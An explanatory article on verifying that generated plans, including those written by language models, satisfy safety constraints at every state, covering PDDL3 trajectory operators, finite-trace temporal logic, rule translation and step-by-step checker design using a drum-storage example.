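# Checking that a generated plan stays safe at every step by symbolic simulation

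## Why a plan that can be executed may still be unsafe

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A program called a planner takes a description of the present situation, the available actions and the desired outcome, and returns a plan, which is a list of actions that should lead from that situation to that outcome. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) mentions planetary rovers, logistics and plant control among the applications.

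A plan can run without errors and reach its goal, yet still pass through a dangerous situation on the way. Symbolic simulation checks for this before anything carries out the plan. A program starts from a description of the initial situation, applies the expected effects of each action in order, and tests each situation along the way against a written safety condition. The check doesn't involve moving a robot or running a physics engine.

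### States, actions and plans

A store might have three bays and hold two drums, A and B, whose contents react with each other, so the drums must never share a bay. Drum A is in bay 1 and drum B is in bay 2, and the manager wants A in bay 2 and B in bay 3.

A *state* is the set of facts true at one moment, here {in(A, 1), in(B, 2)}. By the usual convention, any fact missing from the set counts as false. An *action* has a *precondition*, which must hold in a state for the action to apply there, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. The store needs only one kind of action, move(d, x, y), which takes drum d from bay x to bay y. Its precondition is in(d, x). Its effects make in(d, x) false and in(d, y) true. Every other fact stays as it was, so the next state follows by set arithmetic:

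new state = (old state − facts made false) ∪ facts made true

The *domain model* is the written description of the possible facts and of each action's precondition and effects. Its standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998. PDDL separates the domain model from the individual problem, which consists of the objects, the initial state and the *goal* (the condition the last state must meet). One model of drum-moving can therefore be used for any number of stores. Fox and Long, who extended PDDL to cover time and numbers, kept McDermott's maxim that it should express "physics, not advice", meaning what actions do in the world, without hints on how to search for a plan.

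Applying a plan's actions a₁, …, aₙ in order from the initial state s₀ gives the states s₁, …, sₙ. The sequence s₀, …, sₙ is the plan's *trajectory*.

### Where plans come from

The older kind of planner is a search program. The simplest method, forward search, starts at the initial state, tries the applicable actions, and repeats this from the resulting states until it reaches the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) considers this method too inefficient in practice without further guidance, because it explores irrelevant actions and because even small problems can have exponentially many states. For example, ten drums and ten bays allow ten billion arrangements. Practical systems add a heuristic, an estimate that steers the search towards states that seem closer to the goal. Fast Downward is a well-known planner of this type, and *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006)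 describes it in full.

The newer kind is a large language model, which writes a plan as text from a description of the task. Early studies found such models unreliable even on simple planning tasks, but that has changed. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created new tasks modelled on the latest International Planning Competition and checked the answers with a validator, a program that simulates a plan to test whether it meets the formal requirements. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, while the strongest search planner solved 234. When the researchers disguised all meaningful names, performance fell, though Gemini stayed competitive.

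A forward-search planner computes each state as it builds a plan, so its plans can be executed, at least in its own model. Whether they are safe depends on whether the planner has the safety rules and can handle them. A language model can write down an action without working out the state in which that action would happen, so we can't assume its plans are executable or safe until a checker has gone through them.

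### Executable, goal-reaching and safe

Three properties of a plan need to be distinguished. The definitions here follow *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trains small language models to plan for robots.

- A plan is *executable* if, for every i from 1 to n, the state sᵢ₋₁ satisfies the precondition of aᵢ.
- It is *goal-reaching* if sₙ satisfies the goal.
- It is *safe* if the whole trajectory s₀, …, sₙ satisfies the safety constraints.

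A *safety constraint* is a condition on the trajectory as a whole. The drum rule is an *invariant*, the simplest kind, which must hold in every state. An *ordering constraint* requires one thing to happen before or after another. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a robot has to tighten one nut before a second. A plan that tightens them in the wrong order still ends with both nuts tight. PDDL3, a later version of the language, has operators for writing such constraints.

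Doing nothing in the drum store is executable and safe, but it doesn't achieve the goal. Executability must be checked before safety and goal achievement, because once a precondition fails, the model no longer defines a next state and there is no complete trajectory to judge. The verifier in *SLoSa* therefore checks safety only after every precondition has held. A count of safety violations made this way leaves out any plan that failed a precondition, however dangerous the intention behind it.

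Some checkers keep simulating a plan after one of its steps fails. The engine in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) logs a failed precondition as an error and continues, to give a learning model as much feedback as possible. In a task to put a candle in a gift basket, a plan that omits the step of opening the basket can still earn part of the goal score, although no robot could carry it out. A goal score from this type of engine is therefore not evidence that the plan would run.

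The meaning of "valid" has changed over the years, which can mislead readers of a validator's report. For Fox and Long, a valid plan is one that can be executed and ends in a state satisfying the goal, regardless of what happens in between. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, moved the requirement from the final state to the entire trajectory. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) defines a valid plan as one where the preconditions hold, the last state satisfies the goal, and the state sequence satisfies every constraint in the problem. If the problem contains no constraints, "valid" means what it did before PDDL3. The first thing to check about a plan that passed as valid is therefore whether anyone wrote the safety rule into the problem.

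### Two orders for two drums

The obvious plan for the store follows the wording of the goal, moving A to bay 2 and then B to bay 3. The alternative makes the same two moves in the opposite order.

| State | A first, then B | Same bay? | B first, then A | Same bay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | A in 1, B in 2 | no | A in 1, B in 2 | no |
| s₁ | A in 2, B in 2 | **yes** | A in 1, B in 3 | no |
| s₂ | A in 2, B in 3 | no | A in 2, B in 3 | no |

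Both plans are executable, since each drum is where the move requires it to be. They start in the same state and end in the same goal state. They differ only in s₁, where the first plan has put two reactive drums side by side.

This is physically possible, because the bay has room for two drums and whatever carries them can set A down next to B. Gerevini and Long had such cases in mind when they allowed constraints in the domain model itself. These constraints are safety or operating conditions, such as legal requirements or operating procedures, that are "not physical limitations" but that every valid plan must still respect.

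One way to rule out the bad plan is to change the model, giving the move action a second precondition that bay y be empty. One of the two compilers that Mantenoglou and colleagues built does this automatically for rules that must always hold, by adding to each action the precondition that the rule will still be true afterwards. Doing it by hand is riskier, because every action that could bring the drums together needs the extra precondition, including any added later, such as a delivery action. When a plan fails, people also need to know whether a move is impossible or the store forbids it, and the merged model makes this harder to tell.

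### What different tests can detect

A trial that reports only whether the actions ran accepts both drum plans. A symbolic simulation that checks only preconditions has the same problem. *PSALM-V* (2025) describes a step called trajectory prospection, in which the system simulates the first five actions of a proposed sequence before acting in the environment and resamples any action whose precondition would fail. This avoids wasted attempts, but it checks only executability, so the A-first plan would pass.

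A test of the final state accepts both drum plans too. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for household robots, illustrates the same problem with an apple and a stained plate. If a robot puts the apple on the plate and wipes off the stains afterwards, the result is a clean plate with an apple on it, which passes a test of the final state. The benchmark therefore reports both a success rate, which counts tasks whose goal the robot reached regardless of what happened on the way, and a safe success rate, which also requires that the robot met every safety condition the task triggered.

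Final-state tests are still useful for some safety conditions. *EMBGuard* (2026) distinguishes process safety goals, which apply at every step, from termination safety goals, which apply only at the end. "The stove is off" is a termination goal, because requiring it in every state would rule out any plan that uses the stove to cook.

A checker can also go wrong by judging each action separately against the initial scene. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that turns on a burner and then places napkins beside the stove. Each step looks harmless against the initial scene, where the burner is off and no napkins are near it, but together they can start a fire. The same method can raise false alarms. In the safe plan for the drums, B has left bay 2 by the time A arrives, but the checker flags "move A to bay 2" because B is there in the initial scene.

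Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train a vision-language model to judge the complete plan together with an image of the scene. Its two-billion-parameter version averaged 87.15% accuracy over their test sets. A symbolic check of every state makes no statistical errors of this kind, but it covers only the facts and effects that someone wrote into the symbolic model.

In the drum example, testing every state shows that the A-first plan fails at s₁ and the B-first plan passes. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer example. A language model proposes seven steps for heating a pot: find the microwave, pick up the pot, find the microwave again, open it, put the pot in, close it, turn it on. The checker applies each action to a copy of the scene description and then looks for hazards. Its rule matches any state in which a microwave is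 on and contains something made of metal. The first six states do not match. After the seventh action the microwave is on, and the background knowledge includes that pots are metal, so the checker rejects the plan at step 7. Testing only the final state would also have caught this hazard, but would have missed it if the plan had gone on to switch the microwave off and take the pot out.

A check of "every state" has to include the first and last states. *EMBGuard* evaluates its process safety goals immediately before each action. Taken literally, this covers s₀ to s₆ of the seven-step plan and misses the running microwave in s₇. Wu and colleagues' loop tests after each action, which covers s₁ to s₇, so a hazard already present in s₀ goes unnoticed until after the first action. Mantenoglou and colleagues define a condition that must always hold over s₀ to sₙ inclusive, which is the range an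 invariant needs.

A checker can also attach the rule to actions. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) requires each action aᵢ to be among those permitted in the state sᵢ₋₁. For the drums, the rule would be "never move a drum into an occupied bay". When effects are fixed, sᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ determine sᵢ, so for an invariant the two formulations give the same result for every state after the initial one. They differ on ordering constraints, where the current state may not record what happened earlier.

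### Two meanings of symbolic simulation

The drum and microwave checks track a single, fully known state. They are symbolic because the state consists of facts such as in(A, 1) rather than positions, masses and forces. Tracking one state is enough when the start is known and the effects are fixed because, as Fox and Long note, an executable plan produces exactly one trace. A plan of n actions has n + 1 states, so checking each state once is enough to determine whether the plan stays safe.

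In hardware and software verification the term usually has a stronger meaning. Engineers there put variables in place of known values and so follow many possible runs at once. The counterpart in planning is a *symbolic state set*, a formula that stands for many possible states. Suppose the night shift may have moved drum B, and nobody wrote down whether it is now in bay 2 or bay 3. The starting formula is

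in(A, 1) ∧ (in(B, 2) ∨ in(B, 3))

and the action move(A, 1, 2) turns it into

in(A, 2) ∧ (in(B, 2) ∨ in(B, 3)).

The checker now tests whether any state that fits this formula has both drums in one bay. The state with B in bay 2 does, so the move is not safe from every possible start. A simulation of a single state that began from the guess "B is in bay 3" would have accepted the move. With only two possible starting states, one could run the single-state check on each. But twenty independent yes-or-no unknowns give 1,048,576 starting states, which makes using a formula more attractive.

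Leaving an uncertain fact out of the initial state does not mark it as unknown. If unlisted facts are treated as false, a store description that gives no location for B places B in no bay, so a plan that moves A into bay 2 passes the check even if B is already there. For this reason, Wu and colleagues reject the convention for robots that perceive only part of a scene. Their checker can return "unknown" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", in which case it asks the user for the missing fact.

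## Writing the safety condition so that a program can test it

The rule that drums A and B must never share a bay is plain enough to a storekeeper. A program can test it only as a formula over the facts in the domain model, with an operator that fixes which states of the trajectory the formula applies to. In PDDL3 the rule looks like this:

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?x - bay)
    (not (and (in A ?x) (in B ?x))))))
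```

In PDDL, each operator comes before the things it applies to, and ?x stands for any bay. The inner formula is true in a state where no bay holds both drums, and "always" requires it to be true in every state of the trajectory. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) allows this block in either the problem file or the domain file, with the same effect as adding the constraints to the goal. A condition in the ordinary goal section without an operator applies only to the last state, so the A-first plan would satisfy a drum rule written there without "always".

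### Five operators

PDDL3 has five operators that need no clock, not counting "at end", which means the same as an ordinary goal condition. Its deadline operators are for timed plans. To write a rule with each of the five, suppose the store also has a scale, which is another place a drum can go, and that the fact open(A) is true while the lid of drum A is off.

| Operator | Condition on the trajectory s₀, …, sₙ | Example rule |
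|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds in sᵢ for every i from 0 to n | A and B never share a bay |
| sometime φ | φ holds in sᵢ for at least one i | A goes on the scale at some point |
| at-most-once φ | the states where φ holds form at most one unbroken run | A's lid is off during one period at most |
| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ holds in sᵢ, then ψ holds in some sⱼ with j < i | A enters bay 2 only after a visit to the scale |
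| sometime-after φ ψ | if φ holds in sᵢ, then ψ holds in some sⱼ with i ≤ j ≤ n | whenever A's lid is off, it is on again later |

The compilers of Mantenoglou and colleagues cover the same five operators, as does *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning tasks with constraints in ordinary language. Xu and colleagues sort their robot safety rules into four patterns, which need only three operators. They use "always" with a negation to forbid the robot from using a resource, "sometime" to require an inspection, "sometime-before" to set an order, and both "sometime" and "sometime-before" to require passing through a safe intermediate state.

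The definitions are short, but several of them differ from what the English words suggest.

"Always" includes s₀. If the two drums start out together in bay 2 and the job is to separate them, every plan violates the drum rule before its first action, including the plan that fixes the problem. For that job the author can apply "at-most-once" to the condition that the drums share a bay. This tolerates the initial period of sharing and forbids a second one, and an ordinary goal condition makes sure that the period ends. (If the drums start apart, the same constraint would allow them to meet once, so it is no substitute for the invariant in general.)

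"At-most-once" allows a condition to hold during at most one unbroken period, which can last any number of states. If the condition is that a lid is off, the lid can stay off for five consecutive states, or from the first state to the last. A plan breaks the rule if the lid comes off for one state, goes back on, and comes off again.

"Sometime-before" causes the most trouble. Its arguments come in the opposite order to the events, so to require that nut 1 is tight before nut 2, Xu and colleagues write nut 2 first. It is also strict, because j must be smaller than i. An action that makes φ and ψ true at the same moment violates it, and so does any plan that starts with φ already true, since s₀ has no earlier state. Gerevini and Long's example, in which a truck may visit one city only after another, therefore includes the condition that no truck starts in the city that must be visited later.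 The constraint also doesn't require ψ to stay true. A rule that the fan must run before the lid comes off accepts a plan that switches the fan on, switches it off again, and then opens the drum. If the fan has to be running while the lid is off, the right constraint is an invariant, "always, if open(A) then fan-on". Similarly, if a visit to the scale is required before entering bay 2, one visit satisfies the constraint for every later entry.

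"Sometime-after" isn't strict, so ψ may hold in the same state as φ.

The position of a quantifier also changes what a condition requires. Gerevini and Long contrast requiring a state in which all blocks are on the table with the weaker requirement that each block be on the table in some state. In the store, this difference affects safety. "Sometime, every drum is on the scale" requires a state in which both reactive drums are on the scale together, while "for every drum, sometime that drum is on the scale" allows them to be there at different times.

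### Temporal logic on traces that end

These operators are shorthand for a small part of *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Most research on turning safety rules into formulas uses LTL directly. It adds four temporal operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

- G φ: φ holds now and in every later state.
- F φ: φ holds now or in some later state.
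- X φ: φ holds in the next state.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds in every state before that.

In LTL, PDDL3's "always" is G, "sometime" is F, and "sometime-after φ ψ" is G(φ → F ψ). LTL formulas can nest to any depth, whereas the version of PDDL3 in the 2005 report allows only the nesting built into its operators. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that needs more nesting. Whenever a robot visits street 5, it must avoid parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4, which is written G(street5 → (¬lot2 U house4)). Gerevini and Long also deliberately left out X, the "next" operator. When several parts of a plan run at once, a change in an unrelated part may produce the next state, so "next" would not refer to the state the condition's author meant.

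Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, which suits a server that should never stop, but a plan is finite. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out a version for finite traces that has the same operators but gives different results near the end. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing the safety of household agents, uses the rule that whenever the stove is on, a saucepan must be on top of it in the next state: G(on(stove) → X ontop(pan, stove)). If a plan ends with the stove on, the rule fails in the finite version because the last state has no successor. A tool built for infinite sequences may repeat the last state forever, in which case the rule holds at the end if the pan is on the stove.

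Formulas that differ on infinite sequences can also become equivalent on finite traces. On an infinite sequence, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often, and F G φ means that φ holds from some point on. On a finite trace, both mean that φ holds in the last state.

Translating the PDDL3 operator "at-most-once" into LTL can produce a wrong check. Gerevini and Long's list of equivalences gives it as G(φ → (φ U G ¬φ)). Once φ is true, the U requires it to become false later. Suppose drum A may stay in bay 2 during one period only, and the goal has A in bay 2 at the end. The formula then rejects every plan that reaches the goal, although the operator's definition allows φ to remain true up to the last state. Replacing U with "weak until", which also accepts a φ that never stops holding, gives the intended meaning. Anyone who converts PDDL3 constraints to LTL by hand should test the result on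 a plan that ends with φ true.

### Constraint or precondition

The A-first plan fails differently if the drum rule is written as a precondition of the move action (the other drum must not be at the destination) instead of as a constraint. With the constraint, move(A, 1, 2) applies in s₀ and produces an s₁ with both drums in bay 2, where the validator reports a safety violation. The precondition prevents move(A, 1, 2) from applying in s₀, so the validator reports a failed precondition at the first action and the simulation never produces s₁.

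Both versions describe the same store, so whether a failed plan counts as "impossible" or "unsafe" depends partly on how someone wrote the model. Any statistic that sorts failed plans into these two groups has the same dependence. In *SLoSa* the choice also affects training. Xu and colleagues give a plan that breaks a precondition a reward between −0.9 and −0.7, and a plan that breaks a safety constraint a reward between −0.6 and −0.4. A model trained this way would therefore get a harsher penalty for proposing the A-first plan if the drum rule were written as a precondition than if it were written as a safety constraint.

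The precondition works with every planner and validator, including those that don't read PDDL3, and it keeps a search program from exploring states that the rule forbids. It may also be the safer option when a language model writes the files. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) had models write planning problems in several formal languages, each with a one-sentence constraint. The models did consistently worse with PDDL3 than with plain PDDL, because their PDDL3 had more syntax and compilation errors. They did worst on conditions over states, which PDDL3's constraint section is designed to express.

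Writing the rule as a precondition loses some information. A precondition never tests s₀, so if both drums start in bay 2, moving A out satisfies it and the check passes without reporting the unsafe start. The simulation also stops at the first failed precondition, so a reviewer cannot see whether the rest of the plan would have caused further violations. With a separate constraint, the reviewer can switch the rule off and see what the plan does without it. The precondition "the destination is empty" is simpler than "the other drum is not at the destination", but once the store takes in a third, harmless drum, the simpler version forbids some safe arrangements.

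A PDDL precondition refers to one state, and PDDL3 bans temporal operators in preconditions, so expressing an ordering constraint as a precondition requires an extra fact that records the history. One such constraint is that A must visit the scale before it enters bay 2. Once A is back in bay 1, the state {in(A, 1), in(B, 3)} is the same whether or not A has been on the scale, so no precondition over these facts can distinguish the two histories. The author has to add a memory fact, weighed(A), which starts out false unless A begins on the scale. Any action that puts A on the scale makes it true, and no action makes it false again. The precondition for moving A into bay 2 is then weighed(A). Since a precondition is tested in the state before the action's effects, this reproduces the strict j < i of "sometime-before".

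Other operators need similar facts. For "sometime", the goal includes the memory fact. For "sometime-after", one action creates an obligation, another removes it, and the goal requires that none is outstanding. Compilers such as those of Mantenoglou and colleagues can insert these facts automatically. The facts add almost no computation when checking one finished plan, but each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states for a planner.

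Rules about actions also need memory facts, because PDDL3 constraints refer only to states. Gerevini and Long saw the value of referring to actions too, but left it out of PDDL3. For example, Huang and colleagues use the constraint that anyone who moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. To write this in PDDL3, the person writing the constraint needs a fact that records which block has just moved.

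### From a sentence to a formula

Most safety rules are first written as sentences, and language models now do much of the work of translating them into formulas. Schön and colleagues define a correct translation as one equivalent to the intended formula, meaning that exactly the same sequences satisfy both. This test is much stricter than checking that the output is a well-formed formula.

Zhan and colleagues applied it to safety rules for 91 long household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. They gave each model the rule in English, the objects in the scene, and the vocabulary of facts it could use. The model returned LTL formulas, and a program compared each with a reference formula by testing whether any sequence satisfied one but not the other. Four specialists wrote the templates for the reference formulas. The table gives the percentage of formulas equivalent to the reference, with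 separate figures for invariants and ordering constraints where reported.

| Model | All rules | Invariants | Ordering constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 94.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1 | 74.4 | 96.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 50.2 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 18.7 | 74.8 |

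The leading models had little trouble with syntax. GPT-5.5 made no grammatical errors, but 28.4% of its formulas had a different meaning from the reference. DeepSeek's lead is a little smaller than it looks, because its 84.5% seems to leave out the tasks it failed to answer. Its equivalent and non-equivalent formulas add up to about 100%, even though it returned an answer in the required format for only 93.3% of the tasks, against 99.3% for GPT-5.5.

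Invariants were harder than ordering constraints, which is surprising because an invariant has the simpler temporal structure. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to conditional prohibitions, such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby", for which the model has to identify the trigger, attach it to the right objects, and keep the dependency in force throughout. Unconditional prohibitions were much easier.

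Part of the gap may also come from ambiguity in the sentences. One of the rules is "When the appliance is on, do not unplug it". The reference formula forbids every state in which the appliance is both on and unplugged. The sentence could equally be read as forbidding the act of unplugging, which is a condition on two successive states. A formula for that reading would fail the equivalence test. So 71.4% measures agreement with one specialist reading, and the share of formulas that a reasonable person would accept could be higher. Agreement is still the relevant figure for someone who needs the checker to enforce one particular reading.

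In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements, ranging from easy to very hard, from real software specifications. They had six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, translate each requirement five times, which gave 450 formulas. They judged the translations by hand and used their own formulas only as guides, because a loosely worded requirement can have several correct translations. They conclude that general-purpose models can do this task well enough to be useful in practice without special training, though 15 requirements is a small sample.

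One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If two of five formulas are correct, a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time, but pass@3 is 1 − C(3,3)/C(5,3) = 90%. In a safety setting, the higher figure helps only if someone can recognise the correct formula among the three.

Other studies identify which parts of the formula are wrong, and these are seldom the temporal operators. *GinSign* (2025) tested an earlier translator, NL2TL, in three settings. NL2TL got the operator structure right in 95% to 99% of cases, but when the formula also had to use the system's own facts, accuracy fell to 60.1% for traffic lights, 54.4% for search and rescue, and 46.2% for a warehouse. In *U-Define*, a system in which users state their own rules for a plan, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no errors in temporal operators among 36 translated rules. However,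 their fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model chose a wrong name for a fact in 13 cases, for example leaving out "takes" in a rule about taking a battery charger. In four cases it dropped a logical connective, so that, for example, a requirement to give the cook a snack during cooking became a requirement to give a snack at some time.

Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.12% for this translator, but they measure it by string similarity, based on the number of character edits needed to turn the output into the reference. A missing "not" reverses the rule but hardly affects this score, so the figure is not comparable with the equivalence rates in *SENTINEL*.

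Even when the grammar is enforced, many formulas are wrong. *LTLGuard* (2026) constrained the output of a small model, Mistral-7B, and supplied it with relevant examples. The share of well-formed formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share of correct ones rose only from 7.1% to about 40%. Schön and colleagues do without text generation. Their translator is a classifier that answers fixed questions, such as whether the instruction names a place the robot must never enter, and a program assembles the answers into a formula that is always well formed. On a new benchmark of instructions for a mine rover, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model they tested, with about a tenth of the runtime and energy. The version with a fixed list of questions can produce only formulas that its designers anticipated, so they built another that chooses the symbols of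 a nested formula one level at a time.

A person who doesn't read LTL still has to approve the result. Lee and colleagues translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. Newcomb and Ochoa have the model explain which phrase each part of the formula comes from. Both methods help with a dropped condition, but they help less with a wrongly named fact, because the English reads naturally even if no action in the domain model ever changes that fact.

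### Testing the constraint itself

A more reliable way to find out what a constraint does is to run it on plans. Xu and colleagues do this to select training data, and their procedure works equally well for a single rule:

1. Solve the problem without the constraint, and confirm that the resulting baseline plan is executable and reaches the goal.
2. Add the constraint, and confirm that the validator now rejects the baseline plan for a safety violation.
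3. Solve the constrained problem, and confirm that the new plan passes every check.

The drum rule meets all three requirements when the A-first plan is the baseline and the B-first plan is the alternative. Xu and colleagues call such a constraint *behaviour-changing*.

They also tested whether this selection matters by training a four-billion-parameter model separately on two equally large datasets, one with only behaviour-changing constraints and one in which half of the constraints made no difference to the solution. On 200 new tasks, the share of goal-reaching plans that broke a constraint was 0.8% with the selected data and 5.4% with the mixed data, which works out at one plan and six plans. Overall success was 59.0% with the selected data and 53.0% with the mixed data, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak.

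As Xu and colleagues point out, the test depends on the chosen baseline plan, and a wrong constraint can pass it. For example, the drum rule might be written as "A enters bay 2 only after B has been in bay 3". Like the correct rule, this rejects the A-first plan and accepts the B-first plan. But it also accepts a plan that moves B to bay 3, then A to bay 3, and then A to bay 2, which puts the two drums side by side in bay 3. Testing the rule on this third plan exposes the mistake. A small set of test plans is worth keeping for each rule, with some that it must accept and some that it must reject, including one that breaks the rule in a different place from the baseline.

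A constraint may hold for every plan only because it never applies. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) notes that "sometime-before" and "sometime-after" apply only if their first condition occurs, so a rule about bay 7 holds for every plan that never uses bay 7. This is harmless if the rule is meant for other plans, but dangerous if the condition can never occur. Suppose a translator writes the drum rule as "always not together(A, B)", and the domain model declares the fact "together" but has no action that makes it true. Facts not listed in the initial state count as false, so the rule holds in every state, including the one with both drums in bay 2. The naming errors found in *GinSign* and *U-Define* could produce a check that always passes in this way. A parser will catch a name that the model doesn't declare, but not a declared fact that no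 action changes.

An invariant can be tested directly by giving a planner the forbidden condition as its goal. If the planner finds a plan, there is at least one plan for the constraint to reject, and that plan can be added to the test set. If the planner proves that no such plan exists, either the constraint refers to the wrong facts or the preconditions already rule out the hazard. Adding the extra precondition to the move action should rule out the hazard in this way.

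Sometimes no plan can satisfy a constraint. The initial state may already violate it, as when drums start together under a rule that they must always be apart. The goal may also conflict with it. Huang and colleagues include a task to stack a blue block on a red one under the constraint that no stack may be higher than one block. A task can also be impossible when the initial state and the goal both satisfy the constraint. If a store has only two bays and drums move one at a time, drums A and B cannot swap bays without sharing one at some point. The drum rule is correct, but the swap is impossible without a third place to put a drum.

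Rules that are each reasonable may also leave no permitted action when combined. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), which describes a system where one language model proposes LTL rules for another, calls this an over-constrained state. The system then falls back on a minimal set of hand-written rules and later reviews the others. It also removes a rule after the acting model has tried to break it more than a fixed number of times. Removing rules this way makes sense for the efficiency rules that the system learns for itself, but it would be a poor policy for safety rules, because frequent attempts to break one may mean that the hazard is common.

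When the constrained problem seems to have no solution, the author can remove the constraints one at a time to see which one, or which combination, blocks every plan. A planner running out of time doesn't prove that no plan exists, so this works reliably only on problems small enough for the search to finish.

These tests show that a constraint can be broken and can be met, but not that it has the right meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) automates versions of both tests without a domain model, checking only whether some sequence satisfies the formula and whether the formula is non-trivial. Of all the formulas its translator produced, 86.2% were well formed and passed both tests, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference.

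## Running the check step by step

To check a plan, a program needs the domain model, the initial state, the goal, the safety constraints and the plan itself. If the initial state is fully known and the actions happen one at a time, the check is a single loop:

```
check(plan, s0, constraints, goal):
  parse the plan into actions a1 ... an
  if the domain model lacks an action or object in the plan:
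      return FORMAT ERROR
  s <- s0
  for each constraint c:
      if observe(c, s) = broken: return VIOLATION(c, start, s)
  for i = 1 to n:
      if s does not satisfy the precondition of ai:
          return PRECONDITION FAILED(i, ai, s)
      s <- (s - facts ai makes false) + facts ai makes true
      for each constraint c:
          if observe(c, s) = broken: return VIOLATION(c, i, ai, s)
  for each constraint c:
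      if c still requires something: return VIOLATION(c, end, s)
  if s does not satisfy the goal: return GOAL NOT REACHED(s)
  return PASSED
```

The function observe(c, s) tests constraint c in state s and updates the checker's record of c. The checker first tests the constraints in s₀, so it covers hazards present before any action runs. In each round, it tests the action's preconditions in the old state and the constraints in the new one. The last two tests have to wait until the plan ends, because a later action could still supply what is missing.

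Parsing failures should be counted separately when a language model writes the plan. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to plan under PDDL3 safety constraints. Before training, all 50 plans that Llama-8B wrote for one of their four test domains failed to parse.

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents nearly the same loop for household robots, in about 250 lines of Python. The loop stops at the first failure and returns the step number, the action and a reason from a fixed list, such as picking up an object before finding it. But it has no constraint tests, so the A-first drum plan would pass. The paper describes the loop as a safety layer and reports that it blocked 206 unsafe actions, where "unsafe" means that an action's preconditions failed. Adding the lines that test constraints would make this kind of program a safety check.

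### What the checker has to remember

A domain model can record the history needed to check an ordering constraint in memory facts such as weighed(A). The checker can also store this history outside the state, without changing the model. For the five PDDL3 operators, this takes at most two bits per constraint.

| Operator | Stored | In each state, in this order | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| always φ | nothing | fail if φ is false | – |
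| sometime φ | "seen" | if φ is true, set "seen" | fail if "seen" is unset |
| at-most-once φ | "before", "during" or "after" | if φ is true: fail in "after", otherwise go to "during"; if φ is false in "during": go to "after" | – |
| sometime-before φ ψ | "earlier" | fail if φ is true and "earlier" is unset; then, if ψ is true, set "earlier" | – |
| sometime-after φ ψ | "owed" | if φ is true, set "owed"; then, if ψ is true, clear it | fail if "owed" is set |

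For "sometime-before", the checker must test φ before it records ψ. Otherwise, it would accept an action that makes both true at once, which the operator forbids. For "sometime-after", the checker also handles φ first, but because this operator allows ψ to hold in the same state as φ. A constraint over several objects needs separate bits for each object, so "every drum visits the scale at some point" takes ten bits for ten drums.

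These details are easy to get wrong. Patrik Haslum's validator package *INVAL* includes a separate compiler that writes the "sometime-before" bit into the domain model as an extra fact. The compiler also adds that fact to the goal, so A must visit the scale even in plans where it never enters bay 2. The fact always starts out false, even if A begins on the scale. Neither behaviour matches the PDDL3 definition, and one short test plan for each would reveal the difference.

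Nested formulas need something more general than a fixed list of bits. One option is a finite automaton, a small machine that is always in one of a fixed number of modes and changes mode according to what is true in the current state. The robot rule from the previous section, G(street5 → (¬lot2 U house4)), says that after visiting street 5 the robot must avoid parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. Its automaton has two working modes:

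- *Free*: the robot has no outstanding duty. If it is in street 5 and not at house 4, the automaton switches to *bound*.
- *Bound*: if the robot reaches house 4, the automaton switches back to *free*. If it enters lot 2 first, the plan fails.

The plan must also end in *free*, because "until" requires the robot to reach house 4 eventually. In *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, Feather and Smith describe this translation from temporal logic into finite state machines as common practice where speed matters.

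The other option is *formula progression*, which Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza brought into planning in the 1990s. After each state, the checker rewrites the formula into what the rest of the plan still has to satisfy. It replaces each plain fact with true or false according to the current state s, and handles the temporal operators as follows, where prog(φ) is the result of rewriting φ:

- G φ becomes prog(φ) ∧ G φ
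- F φ becomes prog(φ) ∨ F φ
- X φ becomes φ
- φ U ψ becomes prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

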